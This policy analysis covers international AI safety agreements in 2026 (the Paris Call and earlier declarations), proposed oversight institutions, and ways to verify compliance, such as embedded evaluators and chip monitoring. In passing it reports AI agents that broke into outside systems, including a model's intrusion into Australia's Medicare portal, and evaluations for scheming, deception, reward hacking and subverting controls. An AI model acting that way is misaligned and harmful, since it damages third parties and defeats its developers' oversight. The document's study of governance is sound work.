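The most detailed text of 2026 is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November for about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Unlike the Call for Control, it has companies among its signatories.

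The lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the same day that the signatories were six countries, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, and ten companies, the nine above plus Sakana AI. The counts below come from the Dutch list.

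Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had accepted outside audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control signed in Paris. Germany, Australia and Singapore were among those that did not.

**A common framework for evaluation.** The first of the declaration's three commitments is for governments, researchers and developers to establish a shared way of testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. The declaration gives the network of institutes a role, which could make results easier to compare.

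This commitment focuses on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not list mass manipulation. Its list is close to the short list of dangers that states with different fears could be expected to agree on, so it is good evidence for at least part of premise 4.

**Responsibility and accountability.** The second commitment contains most of the declaration's provisions for companies. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because the intrusions of 2026 began in tests and internal work. Governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

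The declaration's wording on open-weight models is more careful. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards, for example through abliteration (editing a model so that it stops refusing requests), and also want to preserve the benefits of openness. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models, could sign this without changing anything.

**Reporting and early warning.** The third commitment is to share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and to develop rapid alert systems. Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers. But the declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident and does not specify who should receive the report. It commits the signatories only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

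### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it does. The group helped organise a 2025 appeal for international "red lines" on AI. The Paris Call has no such lines and sets no level of risk above which a company must hold a model back.

The declaration's text mostly supports this criticism. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can keep this promise without changing its practices, and a company that considers a test inappropriate can refuse it. The declaration has no penalties and no procedure for complaints.

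It is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important way. In 2024 companies promised not to deploy models whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. Their 2026 promise to be able to shut models down is useful in an emergency, but it does not specify when they should do so.

The best reply to CeSIA is that the declaration relies on national law for enforcement. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment has force in France because Mistral AI has to obey the EU's AI Act and the European Commission can fine it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depends largely on American standards, and the American government has set no binding ones for testing models. So far, either company risks little beyond political damage if it promises to accept official oversight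 and later fights a law that would provide it.

The Medicare breach is a useful test of the Paris Call because OpenAI signed it. If the Call had existed in June 2026, it would have given OpenAI a reason to tell Australia sooner, but no deadline. The delay of nearly twelve weeks might have looked bad without clearly breaking any promise. A legal duty to report within 72 hours, like New York's, would have made the same delay an offence if it had covered the incident.

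### The texts side by side

| Text | Who signed | Who stayed out | What it asks of developers | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 | China | Test models, protect weights, report capabilities and incidents | No | Nobody; the OECD publishes companies' own reports |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | General responsibility for safety | No | Nobody |
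| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | No | No official body |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The US, the UK, the EU and others | China | Each state decides | Yes, for states that ratify, once five have | A conference of member states reviews reports |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The US, the UK | Nothing specific | No | Nobody |
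| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Nothing specific | No | Nobody |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | The US, China, the UK, France, Japan, India | Testing before release, access for independent evaluators | No | Nobody yet; it suggests a new institution |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | All other states | Nothing | No | Each government decides what to report |
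| Paris Call, November 2026 (list of 10 November) | 9 countries and 9 companies | The US, China, Google, Meta | Disclosure, some outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | No | National authorities, where they have standards |

No text signed by both the United States and China sets specific requirements for developers. This is what we would expect if premise 3 fails for the states with the most to lose. Both governments accept that AI is dangerous and are willing to discuss it and warn each other, but neither has signed an agreement to restrict its own companies.

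The record so far doesn't prove that China and the United States will never accept the same standards. China was not invited to help write the Hiroshima code, and a government may reject a text because of who drafted it. The United States helped write that code and signed the Council of Europe's convention under President Biden, before its position changed under his successor. Its objection therefore comes at least partly from the present administration rather than from a permanent American interest.

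### Preparing binding rules or replacing them

Supporters of declarations see them as a first step toward binding law. Governments often agree on principles before they agree on duties, because principles are easier to accept and negotiators learn from writing them. In 1985 the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later the Montreal Protocol, which built on the convention, set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

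At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In 2025, California required large developers to publish them, and New York followed. The companies had already done much of the work, so legislators could require it without seeming unreasonable. The Bletchley summit led to institutes that test models, and these institutes formed a network that the Paris Call now proposes to use. The Paris Call says it also builds on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control.

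The ozone example is less encouraging than it first seems, because the Vienna Convention might have remained a promise to do research if circumstances had not changed. Between that agreement and the Montreal Protocol, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the largest American producer of CFCs came to support international limits.

Sceptics think declarations take the place of law. A government under pressure to act can hold a summit instead of passing a law, and a company can point to its signature when a legislator proposes a bill. The sceptics' best evidence is that companies keep making the same promise. The Paris Call repeats the offer of outside scrutiny that they made at the White House in 2023 and again in September 2026. Sceptics argue that if these promises were leading to laws, companies should have less need to repeat them.

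Participation has also shrunk. Of the eight leading developers that the Future of Life Institute compares, six made the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. This decline suggests that the process is not building steadily towards a common rule for these companies.

The agreements seem to have become more concrete on testing methods and incident reporting, but to have gone backwards on limits since Seoul. The Bletchley Declaration only mentioned testing, while the Paris Call proposes a common format, a public repository and a way of classifying incidents. The governments that signed in Paris did not try to write a common limit to replace the ones companies had set for themselves.

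Whether promises become law has also depended less on the declarations than on legislators. California made the frameworks mandatory without having signed any of these texts, and the EU began writing its AI Act before the first of them. The United Kingdom will be an important test. It signed the Paris Call, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the coming British presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. If Britain wrote the Paris commitments into law, they would apply to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, which is based there, even though its owner, Google, refused to sign.

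## Proposed institutions

No text that governments have signed creates a body with power over AI developers, though the Call for Control suggested exploring one. Researchers have been designing such bodies since at least 2023. The designs differ mainly in who applies the rules to companies and what happens to states that don't join.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work in four steps:

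1. Member states agree on minimum safety standards for frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state's laws and regulator are good enough, and certifies the state if they are.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling those states specialised chips and other inputs.

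The IAIO would not need to see any company's model. This matters to states with leading developers, because a foreign inspector could be a spy. But a state with no trained testers could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

The trade ban is meant to solve the prisoner's dilemma. In Case A of the two-state model, the ban would be enough if a state lost more by being excluded from members' markets than the 2 points it gains by leaving its developers unregulated. The ban also makes regulatory arbitrage less attractive, since a company that moves to a haven loses its customers in member states.

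Sanctions also create a cooperation problem, because each member would like to keep trading with the haven while the others bear the cost of the ban. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying AI products from a haven would lose its own certificate. Members would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing sanctions, rather than to enforce them.

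The import ban is probably too broad. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car from an uncertified state whether an AI system wrote its software. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be much easier to apply, though it would cost the uncertified state less.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. No summit since then has created it. They also allowed for a small group of states to start alone and admit others later, as a fallback if wider talks failed.

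### What aviation, shipping and banking show

The IAIO borrows from existing bodies in other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) covers air travel, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) covers shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) deals with money laundering. All three set standards for states and leave states to regulate companies.

| Body | Who applies the standards to companies | How the body checks states | What a failing state risks |
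|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | National aviation authorities | Audits | Other states restrict its airlines |
| IMO | The state where a ship is registered | Audits | Foreign ports inspect and detain its ships |
| FATF | National financial regulators | Reviews by officials from other countries | A place on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary |

Aviation is a good example of successful enforcement. In 2015 an ICAO audit found serious gaps in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the American regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which blocked new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, although the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. Thailand, which depends on tourism, needed those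 routes far more than Japan or the United States needed Thai airlines.

FATF had much less success with the United States. Its reviews in 2006 and 2016 both found that the country failed the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, a gap that makes it easy to launder money through shell companies. Yet FATF never put the United States on its list of problem countries. Listing depends on a country's whole record, and the American record was better in other areas. It is also hard to imagine banks treating the country that issues the dollar as a risky customer. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their real owners. FATF raised the rating in 2024, but a year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

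AI regulators face a problem similar to one in shipping, where an owner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another. Ports deal with this by inspecting foreign ships when they arrive, including ships from states that never ratified the relevant treaty. AI regulators could similarly test a foreign model before it goes on sale, whether or not its home state is certified. But these tests would miss models that aren't for sale, such as the internal OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

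### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they have, inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and the agency can report violations to the UN Security Council. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks.

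Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adapts this system in three parts. The first is national regulators, which would start by requiring companies to give notice of very large training runs and might later require a risk assessment or even permission. They could also hold back a model whose test results were not good enough.

An International AI Agency would harmonise national rules and monitor whether states followed them. It would grow out of the existing network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits, which would give states without a leading AI developer a reason to join.

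Finally, a Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states certified by the agency to import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because so few companies make them. The products that the main nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

The agency addresses the assurance problem in Case C by giving each state evidence of what the other is doing. The chip agreement addresses Case A by punishing a state that leaves its developers unregulated. It is much narrower than the IAIO's import ban, and customs officers can recognise a crate of chips more easily than a car with AI somewhere in its supply chain.

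Belfield's plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and Belfield considered a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms removed that need. This has partly happened, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A state without advanced chips would still struggle to run experiments or serve customers, so the chip agreement would keep much of its effect. But an agency that monitored only very large training runs could miss dangerous models.

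Belfield also explores a different way to limit competition, in which the United States and its allies would move their largest training runs into one secure public-private project. Companies inside the project would no longer race each other, which could slow development a lot, because most of the pressure to hurry in Gan's model came from the prize for finishing first. The project would not ease the race with China and could make it worse, because the Chinese government would see a joint project led by the US government as a national effort to win. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase.

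### A treaty that pauses development only when necessary

A government that doubts the worst dangers may refuse to make sacrifices to prevent them, so *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty. Audits would begin once a model passed a compute threshold, but developers would have to stop only if the auditors found an unacceptable risk.

The auditors would examine the model, the company's risk management and its protection against theft. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits. According to a summary of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, public bodies would test models during development, with at least partial access to their inner workings. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused.

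A government that considers loss of control a fantasy would expect the pause never to happen, so it would see the audits as the only burden of signing, while a government that fears loss of control would gain a way to pause dangerous work. Wagman's proposed pact, which would slow specified work when agreed warning signs appeared, relies on similar reasoning.

The effect of the conditional treaty depends on whether developers have to prove that a system is safe or auditors have to prove that it is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe, so a strict auditor might never be satisfied with a developer's proof, and the treaty could become a permanent ban on larger models. If the burden falls on auditors, a harmful model could pass because nobody found the right test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes supporters of both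 positions. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough that policymakers would accept a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

The treaty leans towards the second position, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. A sceptical government could therefore reasonably suspect that it was agreeing to more than audits. States could reduce this suspicion by naming in advance a few results that would trigger a pause, though the list would miss unforeseen dangers.

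The threshold would also be controversial. Treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds than national laws do, ranging from 10^21 operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Some proposals allow larger models only in a joint international laboratory, but the conditional treaty makes no exception for such a laboratory. This seems sensible, because an international laboratory could also lose control of a model.

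### A halt to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to stop part of AI development. It argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods.

The draft agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would bar signatories from developing AI capabilities that might lead to superintelligence. It would require monitoring of training runs above one threshold and prohibit those above a higher one. It would also restrict some research, presumably because better algorithms could let a smaller, legal training run produce the same capabilities as a prohibited one.

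MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article III, each state would have one vote in a conference that set overall policy and could revise the treaty's annexes. A council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would handle much of the remaining work. The notes in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describe many of the numerical limits as guesses that need more study. They also suggest that some details might belong outside the treaty, much as the IAEA settled the details of its inspections with each country separately.

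The case for the halt assumes different incentives. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk, argued that unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage over rivals, a superintelligence that nobody can control kills its owner too. If governments believed this, they would need hardly any trust in one another. If the harm in Case C were 600 points instead of 10, a state would do better by constraining its developers as long as it saw more than a 1% chance that its rival would do the same.

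A government that expects to control its superintelligence sees building it as enormously beneficial rather than suicidal. The speaker accepted that the perceived benefits could be very high. If MIRI is wrong about the danger, a halt would also delay medical and scientific progress by years. States could first try smaller steps that keep a later halt possible, an option acknowledged in the notes to the draft treaty.

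### Martin and Kelly's model

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This would place them in Case B or Case C. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

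Rules on how AI systems are developed would address dangers that a test just before release would miss. The intrusions of 2026 began in tests and internal work, so a standard for sealing off test environments might have prevented at least some of them.

Martin and Kelly had already compared AI companies to biological laboratories in August, in Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*. The World Health Organization sets standards for handling dangerous pathogens, and many states have put them into national law or guidance. Laboratories need stronger containment for more dangerous pathogens. Similarly, companies would do their riskiest work on frontier models only in the most secure facilities. Martin and Kelly think the danger from AI more intelligent than people will eventually require a treaty, but they think reaching one will be very difficult.

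The WHO's standards spread without a trade ban, largely because a virus that escapes from a laboratory infects the people who live nearby first. Poor containment of an AI agent may hurt foreigners instead, as Australia found. Companies also compete much harder to release AI models than laboratories do to study viruses, so they have more to gain by skipping precautions. Similar standards for AI would probably need some penalty that the WHO's lack.

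In the meantime, Martin and Kelly want each government to follow published criteria when it uses its power over AI, and to be open to review. The American order of June 2026 did not meet that standard. Meeting it would help other countries even without a treaty, because they could see what a government was asking of its companies and copy it.

### If a major developer's home state refuses

If the home state of a leading AI developer refuses to join any of these schemes, the IAIO's members can threaten to stop buying that state's AI products. Whether this works depends on which side needs the trade more.

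Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would cost H the $20 billion a year in profit that its companies earn from customers in member states. Those customers could switch to other products, but they would be $80 billion a year worse off. H could reasonably doubt that the members would go through with the ban or keep it up for long.

If H were the customer and the members were the suppliers, the same trade would give the members much more power over H. Cutting H off would cost H $80 billion and the members only $20 billion. Trade sanctions therefore work best against states that buy AI, although the states that sell it matter most for safety. Thailand was in the customer's position, and the United States under FATF was closer to the supplier's.

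A supplier can also retaliate. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, a single government order took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. If the members banned American AI products, the United States could respond by withholding chips they need to build their own.

The members would have some leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, so neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is likely to join an embargo against the United States.

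If China refused, threatening to withhold the best chips would have little effect, because the United States already bans their sale to China. An import ban would also do little about Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. Relaxing the chip controls might achieve more. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests that after a deal, the two countries could govern computing power on equal terms, instead of one side imposing controls on the other.

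Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a deal that limits both countries. The threat is useful only if it is conditional, because China has no reason to negotiate if it expects restrictions whatever it does.

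Inspections do little to restrain a state that refuses them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The main nuclear exporters withheld most of their technology from India for years, but in 2008, with American support, they made an exception for India even though it still had not joined. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could report a state that refused inspections to the Security Council, but if that state were the United States or China, it could veto any response. Belfield's allied project would not exist if the United States refused to lead it.

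The conditional treaty would bind only its members. If they paused their developers while H continued, they could end up like the state in Case C that is alone in constraining its developers and scores −16, the worst result in that case. They could avoid this by agreeing that the treaty would take effect only after every leading AI state had ratified it. The UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with such a clause in 1996, and that treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 states named in the clause have not ratified it.

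MIRI proposes the most forceful response to states that refuse to join. Its coalition would control chips and research, put legal pressure on those states and keep technical means ready to disrupt prohibited projects. This might be enough against a small country that hosts such projects, but sabotaging an American or Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power. MIRI regards both countries as necessary members. Martin and Kelly's model also depends on both joining, since neither gets mutual restraint if the other refuses.

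Without State H, the members could still test models from its companies before allowing their sale, as ports inspect ships from states outside the treaties, and could share the results and their own incident reports. A home state's refusal therefore matters much less for rules about products than for limits on development. None of the designs has a convincing way to stop a company in the United States or China from training a dangerous model if its government wants the training to continue.

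### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Some sceptics think better designs will not help. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, examines why neither the United States nor China will accept binding limits. It argues that rapid progress "may only become possible" once the harm from inaction has become too great. A crisis gives governments less time to decide, weakens those who could block an agreement and makes cooperation look necessary.

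Proponents cite past crises that led to new rules and stronger institutions. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to new rules on nuclear safety. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules for banks. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment, led states to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies.

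The events of 2026 fit this pattern on a small scale. AI agents broke into outside systems and caused minor damage. Within months, governments had made minor commitments: 20 countries had called for common standards, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about incidents.

Governments can agree on international rules without a disaster to prompt them. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had come into general use. Armies gave up little under that ban, which suggests that states can agree early on measures that demand little of them. A duty to report AI incidents might be such a measure, but a limit on the development of frontier models would not be.

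A crisis could also make cooperation harder. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the world's disjointed response to COVID-19, in which many countries stopped exporting masks and other medical supplies, as a warning. After a serious AI incident, a government might put its developers under military control, or blame an accident on an attack by a rival. A crisis that began with a severe loss of control might leave nobody able to negotiate.

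For these reasons, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, so that negotiators can use them quickly. They also want safety institutes to have formal powers in an emergency, companies to have working shutdown procedures, and rival governments to have private channels between officials and experts.

The response to Chernobyl supports this advice. Governments could adopt the early notification convention within months of the accident because the IAEA already existed and in 1985 had published guidelines on what states should report after a release of radioactive material that could cross a border. The Financial Stability Board likewise grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries had set up in 1999, eight years before the financial crisis began.

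Chatham House suggests that, when drafting a treaty, negotiators put off the difficult questions of enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty until states are ready to bring it into force. This would make drafting easier, but governments would have to decide during an emergency how to deal with a supplier state that refuses to join. They could at least work out a few options beforehand, such as which chip sales they would restrict or restore and which votes would be enough to do so.

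Governments do not have to choose one institution now. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three broad possibilities: stopping the technology's spread, checking compliance with agreed limits, and giving one international body a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to know which was most feasible, but that some steps would be valuable in all three cases. A chip registry like those proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues seems to be one of these steps. It would show governments where the advanced chips were, which would help if they later decided to withhold chips, inspect data centres or gather the largest training runs in one place.

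## How compliance could be checked

Premise 5 is that states can check whether developers in other jurisdictions comply. To do this, a regulator has to find out whether a company obeys the rules, and other governments have to find out whether that regulator enforces them. In 2026 AI companies let outsiders examine their work much more closely, which made it easier to check the companies but did little to help governments check each other's regulators.

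### Obeying a regulator and convincing a rival

Suppose Countries A and B adopt the same bioweapons test, and a developer in A reports that its model passed. A's regulator can demand the test records, question staff and fine the company for lying. B can only ask A's regulator, which may have too few staff to check the result, or may avoid checking because its government wants the company to beat its competitors.

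The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The convention did not provide for inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Domestic regulation could not have exposed Biopreparat, because the government responsible for enforcing the ban was breaking it.

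What B learns from a favourable report depends on how often a cheat would also get one. Say that B thinks it equally likely that A enforces the standard and that A ignores it. An auditor under the control of A's government reports compliance 95% of the time when A complies and 80% of the time when it doesn't (these figures are invented). After a favourable report, B's confidence rises from 50% to only

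0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

If an independent inspector would pass a cheat only 20% of the time, B's confidence rises to 83%. Only the independent inspector's report would raise B's confidence above the 60% needed to make restraint worthwhile in the earlier assurance problem.

### Company reports and outside audits

Disclosure by the company is the easiest evidence to obtain. It works best when someone else can contradict a false statement, as the victim of a break-in sometimes can. If a company misreports a bad test result on an unreleased model, nobody outside the company can correct it. The company may also be unaware of a problem. Anthropic, for example, found its models' intrusions only when it went back through its test records.

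Outside auditors can catch some of what a company misses or leaves out, but until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Testing the finished model is still a reasonable way to find out what a customer could do with it.

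METR tried a deeper audit for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. The companies controlled which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A common standard would need comparable evidence from many developers, but these four companies were all American and had all volunteered.

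### METR inside Anthropic

Resident evaluators go further than auditors by working inside a company for weeks or months. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team did the work of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

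The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the improvement were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

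Readers therefore know the verdict and roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

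### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

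The fourth is Apollo Research, which plans to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's terms differ from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, part of their time, for eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| What they see | Internal tools and research data | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
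| Talking to employees | About fifteen interviews | Pre-approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Can the evaluator disclose what is missing? | Yes | Yes |

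Critics thought this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

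The rule on employees' statements sensibly keeps rumours out of a technical report. But a company will be least willing to confirm statements about things it has hidden. Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and several refusals in one report would themselves be a warning.

### Whether a rival would accept such evidence

Wagman argues that evaluators inside companies solve the problem within the laboratory but not between strategic rivals. A Chinese official who read METR's report would see that an American company had invited an American nonprofit, could end the arrangement, and had removed most of the best evidence. American officials would presumably dismiss a similar report on Alibaba by an institute in Beijing.

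Some American readers are unconvinced too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a less persuasive reason to ignore its findings, because METR has been open about both its ties and its redactions.

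A more independent evaluator would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers, so the evidence most likely to convince China about the pace of American research could also help China catch up. This problem is worst for limits on development and smaller for incident reporting, because a company can report that an agent broke into a hospital without explaining how it trained the agent.

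Even allied governments are not guaranteed access to new models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, and that people in Britain feared the US government alone would review frontier models. By December the institute was testing a new Anthropic model before release. A foreign institute in this position can learn a lot, but it cannot promise other governments that it will see the next model.

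### Whistleblowers

An employee may know of something no inspector would think to ask about, as Pasechnik did. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

Whistleblower protections mostly help a regulator watch its own country's companies. An engineer in Shanghai who told the US government about a dangerous model could face espionage charges, as could an engineer in San Francisco who gave a company's secrets to the Chinese government. A treaty could require each state to protect people who report to an international body, but a state that was already violating the treaty would have reason to break that promise too. A lack of reports is also weak evidence of compliance, because employees may be too afraid to report violations.

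### Chips and data centres

Hardware monitoring depends less on anyone's honesty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeats one layer may still get caught by another. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but engineers have yet to build many of the technologies or test them against determined attackers.

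*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Governments could therefore begin checking compliance before the research is finished if they were willing to let inspectors in. Better devices would mainly make the inspections less intrusive, which may be what persuades governments to accept them.

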